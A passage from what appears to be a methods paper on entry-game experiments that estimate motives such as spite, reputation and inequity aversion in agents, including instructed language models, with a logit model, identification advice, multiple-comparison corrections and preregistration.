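| Human experts | 73 percent | 64 percent |

The preference that experts were instructed to have mattered far more than reputation. The effect of reputation also depended on that preference, which an experiment with only one kind of expert would have missed. For example, experts told to care about fairness gave unnecessary expensive treatments about 22 percentage points more often when consumers could recognize the expert.

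Consumers chose experts mainly by price and kept returning to those who had cheated them, so the selfish experts had little to gain from a good reputation. Their constant cheating therefore doesn't show that they were unable to build one. An entry-game experiment can avoid this problem by using scripted entrants that stay out after they see a fight, provided the defender knows they will.

The small effects are also less certain than they look, because Erlei and Meub's regressions use 1,920 observations, one per expert per round, from only 30 markets, and experts in the same market respond to one another's prices. More importantly for the entry game, the experiment measured whether experts sold honestly, not whether they punished others. Experts gained by cheating, nobody could pay to hurt anyone, and no expert had instructions to be spiteful.

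### Estimating several motives at once

When motives combine, the experimenter can estimate their weights together instead of looking for a single motive. In the entry game, the value of fighting over accommodating might be

V = −c + αG + σL + rLE + pS + kT + h

The defender gives up c by fighting (2 in the base version), G is how much the fight reduces its shortfall (4), and L is what the entrant loses (6). E is 1 if the entrant chose to come in, S is 1 if later entrants will see the fight, and T is 1 if the defender made a threat. Otherwise each is 0. The weights are α for inequity aversion, σ for spite, r for retaliation, p for reputation and k for keeping one's word, and h is a constant pull toward fighting, such as a habit. When a fight puts the defender ahead, the formula also needs a penalty for the lead. The chance of a fight is 1/(1 + e^(−λV)), where λ measures how consistently the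 agent chooses the better option.

The experiment has to vary several conditions for the formula to separate its parameters. If every fight takes 6 points from the entrant, σ = 0.2 and h = 1.2 predict the same choices. If every entrant chooses to come in, the data can identify only the sum of σ and r. The loss from fighting, c, also has to vary, because a test at a single value might not detect mild spite.

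Motives may also strengthen each other. Spite makes deterrence worth more, so the weight on being seen may grow with σ. A test for this has to account for the starting rate of fighting, because the same weight has different effects at different rates. A value of pS that raises fighting from 45 to 60 percent would raise a 5 percent rate only to about 9 percent. Højmark and colleagues report their effects in log-odds, which avoids this distortion.

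Abels and colleagues show how much precision to expect when models are instructed to have particular preferences. On their inequality scale, which runs from −1 (seeking it) to 1 (avoiding it), the average estimates for the two extremes were −0.99 and 0.98, but an instructed −0.5 was estimated at −0.27. The estimate may be wrong, or the models may not have followed the moderate instruction exactly. Testing a scripted agent with a weight of −0.5 would help show which, because its true weight is known.

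Abels and colleagues also checked their fits by leaving out every repetition of some scenarios and predicting the choices in them. An entry-game experiment should do the same with its wordings. A formula with this many weights can fit almost any set of choices, so predicting new ones is a much better test.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

Testing six models under five manipulations gives 30 comparisons. If no manipulation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 79 percent. This problem is worse with language models because researchers can try another wording with almost no time or money.

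Lin recommends choosing a few main comparisons before collecting the data, correcting for the number of comparisons, and labeling everything else exploratory. With three main comparisons, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0167, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the required sample from 170 to about 230 encounters per condition.

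The plan should give the direction of change expected under each motive, the largest difference that will still count as no change, the prompt wordings, and how answers the software can't read will be handled. Lin also wants researchers to report the prompts they tried and abandoned.

Since the game usually needs some adjustment, Lin suggests registering the plan in two stages. The experimenter first registers how the controls will be tested, and registers the main predictions only after the controls pass.
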